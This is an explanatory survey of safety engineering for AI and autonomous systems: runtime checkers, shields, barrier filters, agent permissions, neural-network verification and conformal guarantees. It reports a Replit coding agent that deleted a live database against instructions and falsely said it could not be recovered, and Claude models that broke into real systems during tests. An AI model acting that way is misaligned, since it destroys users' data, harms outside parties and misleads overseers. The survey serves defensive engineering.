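Both safety designs prevented every collision, but the older one almost always stopped for an obstacle that was not in the way. When the newer design completed the route, it took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the model alone.

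When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither guarded car finished the route, because the simulation ended when the car stopped. The researchers then used another simulator with planning software that could change course when the checker reported an obstacle, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%). How often a checker keeps a car from finishing its route therefore depends largely on whether the main system can respond to the checker's warnings before the emergency brake takes over.

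Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence by themselves, since they are consistent with a collision rate of up to 26%. Most of the case for safety depends on a proof that the checker will detect a large enough obstacle in time if the car stays below a certain speed. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover oncoming traffic or a pedestrian who steps into the road.

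### Shields

A cautious rule can be simple for a car approaching a parked lorry, but in other systems an action may cause trouble only several steps later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to calculate in advance which actions are safe. The method treats safety as a game between the system and its environment. A state is safe only if the system has some action that keeps it in a safe state whatever the environment does next. A *shield* then blocks every action that could lead out of the safe states.

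In one example, a water tank must always contain between 1 and 20 litres. Users draw 0 to 2 litres per second. A valve adds 3 litres per second when open, and must stay open for at least three seconds each time. If the tank contains less than 3 litres, the shield has to open the valve, because users could otherwise draw the level below 1 litre within a second. If the tank contains more than 11 litres, the shield must keep a closed valve shut. Opening it at 12 litres would break no rule at that moment, but if nobody used any water, the tank would contain 21 litres three seconds later.

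A shield can give the learning system a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the system has chosen it. Either method also works during training, so the system does not have to empty the tank to learn to avoid doing so. While the tank holds between 3 and 11 litres, the shield allows any action, and the system can learn, for example, to save energy.

The guarantee holds however the learning system works, as long as the description of the environment includes everything that could really happen. The description can otherwise be rough. If it leaves out that users sometimes draw 4 litres per second, the shield for the tank can let it run dry.

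### Control barrier functions

For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a *control barrier function*. This is a number h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The rule limits how quickly h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The constant γ sets how cautious the rule is. The rule lets h fall quickly when the system is far from the edge of the safe region but does not let it fall at the edge, so a system that starts in the region stays there. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applied the method to lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

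A *safety filter* enforces the rule with as little interference as possible. *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks* (2022) describes one that passes a command unchanged if it satisfies the rule and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that does.

For the car, let h be the distance to a stopping line just before an obstacle, and set γ to 0.4 per second. Ignoring the braking delay, h falls at the car's speed v, so the rule becomes

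v ≤ 0.4 × h

The speed limit is 20 m/s at 50 metres from the line and 10 m/s at 25 metres. If the model commands 20 m/s at 25 metres, the filter reduces the command to 10 m/s, but it leaves a command of 8 m/s unchanged. A car that follows the limit from 50 metres brakes at 8 m/s² at first and then more and more gently. The filter therefore intervenes earlier than it would with full braking, which would stop the car from 20 m/s in only 25 metres if there were no delay.

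### Flight tests on an F-16

In September 2024, a team tested a related filter called Guardrails on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report the results. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Before each command took effect, the filter mixed it with the command for a backup manoeuvre, which in most tests was a level 180-degree turn:

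command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup's weight, λ, is e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant that sets how sharply the filter takes over. The filter calculates h by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and finding how close it would come to a limit. If β × h is 2.3, the backup has a weight of about 10%. At the edge of the safe region, h is zero and the backup has full control.

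The filter completed all 14 test scenarios over five flights. In one, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and dive through the floor. However, the measured g-forces went past the limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the filter's model of it. That model also ignored wind and treated the aircraft as a single point. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced mildly up and down as control shifted between pilot and filter, and the filter began to intervene earlier than necessary.

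These results are good evidence that a filter can work on a fast, real machine, although none of the flights had an AI pilot. In theory the guarantee holds for any commands, but an AI pilot might produce combinations of commands that expose errors in the simplified model.

### When a limit holds

All of these designs need correct information about the world. The National Academies committee warns that a detector for unfamiliar objects can make mistakes, particularly when an object differs from the training examples in a way that those examples don't differ from one another. Software that checks whether a car is within its intended conditions, such as a freeway in daylight and good weather, can also make mistakes. If it uses a learned vision model to detect fog, it will sometimes miss it. The committee recommends acting cautiously when sensor readings are uncertain. A car that cannot identify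 an object 100 metres ahead should slow down, which also gives the cameras time to get a better view.

The system also needs a safe state to fall back to. The rover can stop in a corridor, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a freeway may cause a crash. An aircraft cannot stop at all, so Guardrails uses a turn instead. In another experiment by Nesti and colleagues, a controller had to balance a pole on a rotating arm. Cutting the power would have let the pole fall, so the safe controller had to keep balancing it.

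The checker must not fail for the same reason as the model. A second copy of a neural network is a poor checker because it will make the same mistakes on the same inputs. *GURU* (2026) notes that nuclear engineers worry most about software faults that every identical copy shares, and that their established defence is to use different designs. The rover's monitor used lidar alone, so poor lighting that confused the camera would not affect it.

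Bansal and colleagues worked out when a checker may safely use information from the model it checks. Their obstacle checker may use lane detection, because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other. It may not use the output of an earlier processing stage that also feeds the model's obstacle detector. Suppose a fault in that stage makes the model miss an obstacle. If the same fault disables the checker 20% of the time, and a missed obstacle leads to a bad driving command 50% of the time, the chance of a bad command is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. With an independent checker, that chance would be zero.

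Because the newer design uses lane detection, a lane-detection error may make it treat an obstacle straight ahead as if it were in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues accept this loss of robustness to reduce unnecessary stops. They point out that both designs guarantee safety only when obstacle detection is the only part that fails.

Finally, a limit helps only if the quantity it restricts reflects the harm to be prevented. Guardrails limited the F-16's altitude, position and g-force, but in some tests the aircraft rapidly lost speed, which none of these limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and its angle to the airflow. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar point about cars. Safety filters usually check whether a command will cause a collision or take the vehicle off the road, but not whether it will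 let the vehicle finish its journey, so an electric ambulance could avoid every obstacle and still run out of charge on the way to hospital.

### Permissions and spending caps for software agents

Engineers can put a checker between a software agent and the tools it uses to send emails, edit files and make payments. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". Every action that affects the outside world should pass through a checker that the agent cannot change or switch off. Instructions and training may make bad actions less likely, but they do not provide such a checker.

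*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the permissions that its task requires. An agent that writes sales reports can have permission to read the sales database but not to change it. As long as the permissions are correct, the agent cannot cause losses by deleting or altering records. It could still email confidential figures to the wrong person, so its email permissions need a limit too. The drawbacks are that the agent cannot fix an error it finds in the database, and that somebody has to update its permissions when its task changes.

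A *spending cap* limits direct financial loss. With a limit of 1,000 dollars per day and an accountant who checks every three days, an agent can waste at most 3,000 dollars before anyone notices. Ten copies of the agent with separate limits can waste 30,000, so it is safer to cap the account they share. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the most frequent rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. A cap limits the loss from such errors, but it does not ensure that a payment is correct, and it delays legitimate large purchases. It also does not limit the damage from an action that costs nothing, such as publishing a customer's medical records.

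### Isolation, rollback and human approval

An *isolated environment* is a separate computer or virtual machine where an agent can work without access to real systems. If the isolation holds, the agent can destroy only what is inside. A coding agent can experiment freely with a copy of a program, but it may be unable to download the software it needs or look up current documentation. Developers can restore some of this access by allowing connections to a short list of approved addresses, though each address is also a possible route for harm.

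*Reversible operations* limit how long damage lasts. If a company backs up its database every hour and the agent cannot change or delete the backups, a deletion destroys at most an hour of changes, though restoring the data also takes time. The company has to pay for storage, and keeping deleted records can conflict with a customer's request to erase them. Some actions, such as leaking a file, cannot be reversed, because people may remember what they read.

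*Human confirmation* makes the agent wait for a person's approval. This prevents a harmful action if the person recognises it, but the person can miss it, so confirmation does not guarantee a maximum loss. It also takes time. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read, the reviewer spends 100 minutes a day reading requests and may start to approve them unread. Asking only about expensive or irreversible actions might reduce this to five requests and two and a half minutes a day.

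A gate that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful combination. For example, a system may be allowed to read a customer list and to send email, but not to email the list to a stranger. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend also monitoring the whole sequence of actions. They also cite experiments in which longer chains of agents, each passing work to the next, sometimes completed more tasks but exceeded their authority more often. The gate should therefore check each important action against the original permission, not against an agent's summary of it.

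Pan and colleagues would test the controls by measuring the share of unsafe actions stopped before they have any outside effect, the time needed to contain the rest, and the number of false alarms. A developer needs all three measures, because a gate that blocked every action would score perfectly on the first.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin tried the rollback function anyway, and it restored the data.

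Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction to the model. The agent still had permission to delete live data, and no check outside the model blocked the deletion. Read-only access to the production database would have prevented it, and a separate development database would have limited the loss to test data. A confirmation step for deletions would have let Lemkin refuse.

The rollback limited the loss, but the agent's false report nearly made it useless, because a user who believed the report might have spent days rebuilding the records by hand. The backup system itself should therefore report whether recovery is possible, for the same reason that a car's obstacle checker needs its own sensor.

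After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. It would also add a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them. Separation adds a step whenever a developer moves a change to the live application, but this is a minor inconvenience compared with losing the data.

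### Cybersecurity tests without isolation

Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the models had been told the tests were a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access.

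Anthropic blamed the models' behavior as well as the configuration. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign in these four cases that the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

Isolation should have limited the harm even if a model behaved recklessly, and a careful model might have stopped even without isolation. In these tests, however, one mistake weakened both protections. The models were told that everything was simulated, which removed a reason to be careful, but the statement was false because the isolation had failed.

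Pan and colleagues discuss failures of this kind more generally and recommend controls that do not rely on the model's judgement. Test environments should block all network connections except those to approved targets, and shut off access automatically if any traffic crosses the boundary. These restrictions make some tests less realistic, since a real attacker can use the internet. Checking that the isolation works has a much smaller drawback. Before each test, software can try to contact a harmless outside address that should be unreachable, and cancel the test if it gets a reply.

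## Proving bounds on a network's outputs

A run-time limit stops a bad output after the model has produced it. For some neural networks, engineers can prove before deployment that certain bad outputs will never occur. *Verification* means proving that for every input x in a stated region X, the network's output f(x) lies in a stated set S:

f(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ X

For example, X could contain every image that differs only slightly from one photograph of a pedestrian, and S could contain the outputs that mean "pedestrian". A proof holds for every input in X, whereas some statistical guarantees hold only on average.

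Testing cannot prove a bound on a network's outputs, because it can miss an input that violates the bound. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight that a network seemed to read reliably. A standard attack with ten random starts and 200 steps found no small change to the image that would fool the network. An exhaustive search then found a change of the permitted size that made the network read the eight as a two.

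### Interval bounds

The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range and calculates the ranges layer by layer. Take a network that computes |x₁ − x₂| from two rectified units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero:

u = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

v = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = u + v

If both inputs can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the differences u and v each lie between −1 and 1. The rectified units turn both ranges into 0 to 1, and adding them gives an output between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1. The calculated upper bound is too high because the ranges do not include the fact that u and v can never both be positive.

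A loose ceiling is still valid, so it cannot lead to a false proof, but it can leave a true claim unproven. Here the output does stay below 1.5, but the method cannot prove it.

The method is also cheap. For a layer with weights W and constants b, it describes each range by its centre μ and half-width r, and calculates

new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W| r

where |W| contains the weights without their minus signs. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice. To prove that an image's label cannot change, it is enough that the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

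Splitting the input region into pieces and bounding each one separately gives a tighter result:

| Split | Pieces | Highest ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ at 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both inputs at 0.5 | 4 | 1 |

Halving every input's range once produces 2 pieces for one input and 32 for five. For the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph, the number of pieces has 925 digits. A verifier can also split on whether each rectified unit is on or off, which solves the small network in two cases but may require 2ⁿ cases for a network with n units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every such problem. Good verifiers avoid most of the work by splitting only where the bounds are too weak.

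### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Developers had compressed the system's original lookup table, which needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, into 45 neural networks that together took less than 3 megabytes. Simulating 1.5 million encounters could not rule out bad advice between the simulated points.

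Each network had 300 rectified units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and both aircraft's speeds. The five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The team checked ten properties. Two of them required that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The verifier proved both properties for 42 networks, taking about 8 hours in total for one and 3.5 hours for the other.

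Other properties were harder to prove. One limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the verifier ran out of time on the remaining four. The verifier also timed out on a property of a single network, and for another property it found an input on which the network's advice violated the property. But it tried far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases, because after it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often settled the rest.

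### The 2026 verification competition

ACAS Xu is now an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a time limit of 116 seconds per problem. Each tool proved the property in 139 problems and found an input that violates it in the other 47.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Almost a third of those problems involved networks with only about 4,000 parameters, so results for separate groups are more informative:

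| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove bounds on its outputs. VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, but there were only 18 problems for it, and some allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers were far smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than rectified units. The percentages for the transformers and for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers would be higher on ordinary images, because the problem sets exclude those that a basic method could solve.

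Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This may not be a better result, because the competition accepts a claimed proof unless some tool finds a counterexample, and the setters had removed transformer problems for which a strong attack could find one. On other networks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as wrong or unsupported. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers, and α,β-CROWN had one.

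Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers run it with limited precision. An output very close to a boundary can therefore fall on the other side. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that separate software can check.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's output can change. If L is a Lipschitz constant of f, then for any two inputs

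|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance between x and y

Distance here means the largest change in any one input. The small network above has L = 2, because raising one input by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 can change the output by 0.2. The output is 0 at the centre of the input square, and no point in the square is more than 0.5 away. The ceiling on the output is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is its actual maximum.

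Suppose each of a classifier's class scores can change by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and the right class leads by a margin m. The lead can shrink by at most 2L per unit of distance, so no input change smaller than m/(2L) can alter the answer. If m = 0.6 and L = 2, the safe distance is 0.15.

Finding the smallest valid L is hard for a large network, so engineers often use the product of its layers' constants instead. In the small network, each layer has a constant of 2, which gives L = 4 and raises the ceiling back to 2. The overestimate can grow with depth. If each of ten layers made the estimate twice as high as necessary, the product would be 1,024 times as high as necessary. Developers can keep every layer's constant small during training, but the network then cannot learn functions that change quickly and may lose accuracy.

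### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* builds a new classifier that is easier to bound. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each colour value. Suppose the most common class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B. The answer then stays the same for every image within the radius

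R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, and R is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.

The formula works because noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so the network must give them similar answers. The winning class loses probability fastest when the boundary between it and the other classes is flat and at right angles to the change in the image. In that worst case, moving the image by σ shifts the boundary by one standard deviation of the noise. R is the distance at which the two leading classes could tie.

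With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Raising p_A to 0.99 and lowering p_B to 0.01 increases it to 1.16.

The method works for networks of any size, because it only needs to run them. But the software has to estimate p_A from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the radius is at most about 3.2σ. With ten times as many copies, the maximum rises only to about 3.8σ.

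More noise gives a larger possible radius but makes images harder to recognise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in 2019 that their smoothed classifiers got 67% of ImageNet photographs right with σ = 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1. At σ = 0.25, 49% of the photographs were both classified correctly and guaranteed within a radius of 0.5. This radius is a distance measured across all of an image's colour values, about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. If all of them change equally, each can move by only a third of one step on the usual 0–255 scale.

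### Certified and ordinary accuracy

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network gets right and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give both kinds of accuracy for networks that their developers trained to be easy to verify. These are the ones with the higher certified accuracy in each setting:

| Images | Permitted change in each colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
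|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so getting the guarantee means giving up a lot of accuracy. Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from the verifier. In the first row, it reached its 1,000-second limit on 6.6% of the images, so as many as 72.6% could actually be safe.

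Networks that are to be verified are usually trained with a loss that includes the worst case. Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to limit how low the score for the right class could fall and how high the other scores could rise, and trained the network on these worst-case scores as well as its normal ones. They began by allowing no change to the input, then slowly increased the amount allowed. Training changed the networks so that the crude bounds became tight.

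In 2018 this gave a certified accuracy of 32.0% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255, only 3.5 points below the 2026 figure. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) likewise found in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that progress on larger changes had stalled. With careful tuning, some older methods did much better than earlier papers had reported and were still among the best.

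### What the proofs leave out

All these image guarantees cover small numerical changes to particular pictures. The National Academies committee points out that changes such as different weather usually matter more for safety, and that simple rules about pixels often cannot describe them. Fog, for example, changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, in a pattern that depends on how far away everything is.

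A proof of this kind also does little to show that the answer is right. If a network labels a cyclist as a lamp post, a verifier may be able to prove that it will make the same mistake on every similar image. To prove that a detector always recognises cyclists, engineers would first have to define in terms of pixels which images contain a cyclist. If they could do that, they would have little need to train a network. Kuwajima and colleagues regard this lack of a specification as one of the main engineering problems with machine learning. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), whose authors include engineers from aerospace, rail and car companies, lists specifying a model and verifying it as separate challenges.

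The committee suggests training a generative model to imitate a real change, such as weather, and verifying the classifier on everything the generative model can produce. The guarantee depends on how well that model imitates the change. One group of problems in the 2026 competition uses this method for slanted handwritten digits, and six tools solved all 72 problems.

The objection is much weaker for small controllers whose inputs are physical quantities. In ACAS Xu, engineers can write a rule such as "if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn", and the proof covers a range of distances, angles and speeds. The 2026 competition also included controllers with two to six inputs, and the tools had to check safety conditions for every state in a bounded range. Three tools solved all 12 of these problems, proving that the conditions held in six and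 finding counterexamples in the other six.

A specification can be flawed even when a network's inputs are physical quantities. One ACAS Xu property, for example, was too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, since the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

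Proving that a controller follows a correct rule is only one part of a safety argument. The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the advice the networks give. Whether following that advice prevents a collision also depends on the sensors and on how both aircraft move. Engineers can account for movement by including a model of the machine in the proof. In another group of problems, two tools settled all 80 questions about the stability of a simulated drone. However, the simulation modeled the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so a real drone could behave differently.

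If the aim is just to keep an output within a fixed range, a filter outside the model takes less effort than a proof. Verification is more useful when the right output depends on the situation, or when the system has no safe action to fall back on.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such proofs to much more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The guarantee may put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

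If an AI system designed a program for an insulin pump, the world model would describe how food and insulin affect blood sugar, and the specification would set a minimum blood-sugar level. The verifier would have to prove that the program never lets blood sugar fall below that minimum in any patient the model covers.

The National Academies committee concluded that existing verification methods cannot scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. This is a strong objection to verifying such a model directly, but a weaker one to the insulin example, where the verifier checks only the program that the model wrote. AI may also make verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition.

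Even better verifiers would need an accurate description of the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model in enough detail, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions precisely enough. That seems right for a question such as whether a new molecule could harm anyone, which would require a detailed model of the human body. An insulin pump needs a much simpler model, which doctors can compare with patients' records. But if the model leaves out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar, a patient who goes for a run could collapse even though the proof of the pump program's safety is valid.

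## Statistical guarantees and abstention

People can label a thousand photographs by whether they show a cyclist, even though nobody can write a formula for this. Statistical methods can use such a labeled sample to guarantee a limit on a model's average loss on new cases. To stay within that limit, the model usually has to give several possible answers or decline to answer.

### Conformal prediction

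Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop it in the late 1990s. The usual version works with any trained model:

1. Developers take labelled cases that the model did not see in training and score how badly it did on each. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
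2. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and choose a cut-off. With n cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and a miss rate of 10%, it is the 90th score.
3. For a new case, they return every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.8. The set then includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives an object a 55% chance of being a pedestrian, 30% a cyclist, 10% a lamp post and 5% a vehicle, the set is "pedestrian or cyclist".

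This works because, if the new case is the same kind as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer.

The proof does not depend on how the model works, so the guarantee holds even for a bad model. But a bad model needs larger sets to meet it. A set of every possible answer always includes the right one, but a car can't use it to identify what is in front of it.

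### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction counts only whether the set misses the right answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to other losses. Their method needs a setting that makes the system more or less cautious, such as the confidence below which a chatbot declines to answer. Developers measure the average loss R on n held-out cases at each setting, then choose the least cautious setting for which

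n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here B is the largest possible loss and α is the target. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

The left-hand side is the average loss over all n + 1 cases if the new case has the largest possible loss. The proof compares the developers' rule with an observer who can see all n + 1 losses and picks the least cautious setting at which they average at most α. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at the observer's setting is at most α. The developers' rule assigns the new case the largest possible loss, so it never picks a less cautious setting than the observer does. The method also assumes that extra caution never increases a loss, so the new case's expected loss under the developers' rule is also at most α.

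Suppose a chatbot's developers have 999 test questions and a target of 0.05. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, while a right answer or "I don't know" has a loss of 0. With B = 1, the rule is

0.999 × R + 0.001 ≤ 0.05

so the measured loss may reach about 0.049, or 49 wrong answers. The chance that the chatbot answers the next question wrongly is then at most 5%.

The target limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the questions the chatbot answers. If the chatbot answered only 100 of the 999 questions and got 49 wrong, it would still meet the target.

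Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of a polyp's pixels on average. They chose the threshold on 1,000 images and measured the result on another 781. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%. For a model that lists the objects in everyday photographs, with the threshold chosen on 4,000 images, it was 9.96%. Both averages were just under the 10% limit, so the thresholds were barely stricter than necessary.

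### The largest possible loss

The chatbot's developers knew that no loss could exceed 1. Suppose instead that a customer-service agent pays refunds, that a wrong refund can cost up to 100 dollars, and that the company wants an average loss of at most 0.05 dollars per request. With 999 test cases, B/(n + 1) is 100/1,000 = 0.1, which is above the target, so no threshold qualifies even if the agent made no mistakes in the test.

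The smallest test that can meet a target of 0.05, with zero measured loss, grows in proportion to B:

| Largest possible loss | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 10 | 199 |
| 100 | 1,999 |
| 10,000 | 199,999 |

When no threshold qualifies, the method uses the most cautious setting, which here means sending every request to a person.

Conformal risk control requires a known maximum loss, B, which the method cannot determine. Suppose the company assumes that B is 1 dollar, but one request in 10,000 triggers a mistake that costs 10,000 dollars. A test of 999 cases has a 90% chance of containing no such mistake. The method could then select a threshold meant to limit the average loss to 0.05 dollars when the true average is at least 1 dollar.

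Something outside the statistical method has to set the maximum, such as payment software that rejects any refund above 100 dollars. Lowering that cap to 10 dollars also reduces the minimum number of test cases needed for the guarantee from 1,999 to 199.

### Limiting large losses

Developers can instead control how often a loss is large. They count a case as 1 if it costs more than, say, 100 dollars, and as 0 otherwise, then apply the same rule with B = 1. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, at most 9 may cost more than 100 dollars. The next case then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding that amount. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an extension of this type that controls a chosen quantile of the loss instead of its average.

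This version does not need a known maximum loss, but it places no limit on losses above 100 dollars, which could be 101 dollars or 10 million. To guarantee a limit on the average of the worst 1% of losses, developers would again need a known maximum, because a test may miss the largest losses.

### What the average hides

The guarantee is an average over cases, so, like average accuracy, it can hide a high error rate on rare cases. It can also hide differences in severity. A model that misses 10% of polyp pixels on average might miss a thin strip at the edge of every polyp, or it might find nine polyps perfectly and overlook the tenth. The average loss is the same, but overlooking a whole polyp is far worse for the patient.

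Developers can get a guarantee for each group of cases, such as photographs taken at night, by setting each group's threshold separately. Each group then needs its own test data: at least 19 cases for a target of 0.05 if the largest loss is 1, and at least 1,999 if it is 100. No such method can give a guarantee for every individual case, because a group of one would not have enough test data.

The guarantee also averages over test samples, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. In the polyp experiment, the share of pixels missed had a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across the random splits. If the results followed a bell curve, the model missed more than the 10% target in about 45% of the splits. Some of that spread came from measuring the result on only 781 images. But a hospital that chooses its threshold once may have a miss rate slightly above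 the target for as long as it uses that threshold.

### Exchangeability

Both methods assume that the test cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging population meet this condition, but distribution shift breaks it, and the average loss can then exceed the target. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to non-exchangeable data. Developers can adapt a threshold by giving more weight to test cases that resemble the new one, but they must then know which differences matter.

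The model must also stay fixed, so developers who update it have to choose the threshold again. Attackers break the assumption too, because they look for inputs on which the system fails.

Statistical guarantees are also harder to obtain for AI agents, because the steps of a task are not exchangeable. A mistake in the third step changes what the agent faces in the fourth. Developers can treat each task as one case, but they then need thousands of complete test tasks if a single task can do a lot of damage.

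### Selective prediction

A system that declines to answer its least certain cases can be more accurate on the rest. In this approach, called *selective prediction*, the system gives each case a confidence score and answers only if the score is above a threshold. The share of cases it answers is its *coverage*.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of all cases. If its confidence scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could answer 80% of cases without an error. At 90% coverage it would have to include some errors, and its accuracy would be 80/90, or about 89%. For a model with overall accuracy a, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

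1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

Real models do worse. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall the selective classification gap. If the model above gets 90% right at 80% coverage, its gap there is 10 percentage points. They set an upper limit on the gap by adding five terms:

- *Noise*: for some of the accepted cases, the input does not settle the answer.
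- *Approximation*: on some accepted cases, the model is wrong where the best possible predictor would be right.
- *Ranking*: the model has more confidence in some of its wrong answers than in some of its right ones, so it accepts the wrong cases.
- *Sampling*: a finite test set gives an inexact measurement. Four times as many test cases halve this term.
- *Training and shift*: the training algorithm did not find the best parameters, or the cases have changed since training.

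The terms overlap, so they need not add up to the gap. Imagine a model whose confidence scores are random and whose accuracy is 80% on a problem without noise. At 80% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 80%, a gap of 20 points. The approximation term is 20 points, because a perfect predictor would make none of these errors. The ranking term is also 20 points, because perfect ranking would exclude all of them. The terms add up to 40 points, twice the gap.

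The paper's formula for the approximation term also needs a correction. As printed, the term is zero for a model that always answers "yes", even where the right answer is usually "no", so the stated limit can fail. The formula works if the term measures the accuracy lost relative to the best possible predictor. The main conclusions rest on experiments and a simple argument about ranking, so this error does not affect them.

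### Experiments on the gap

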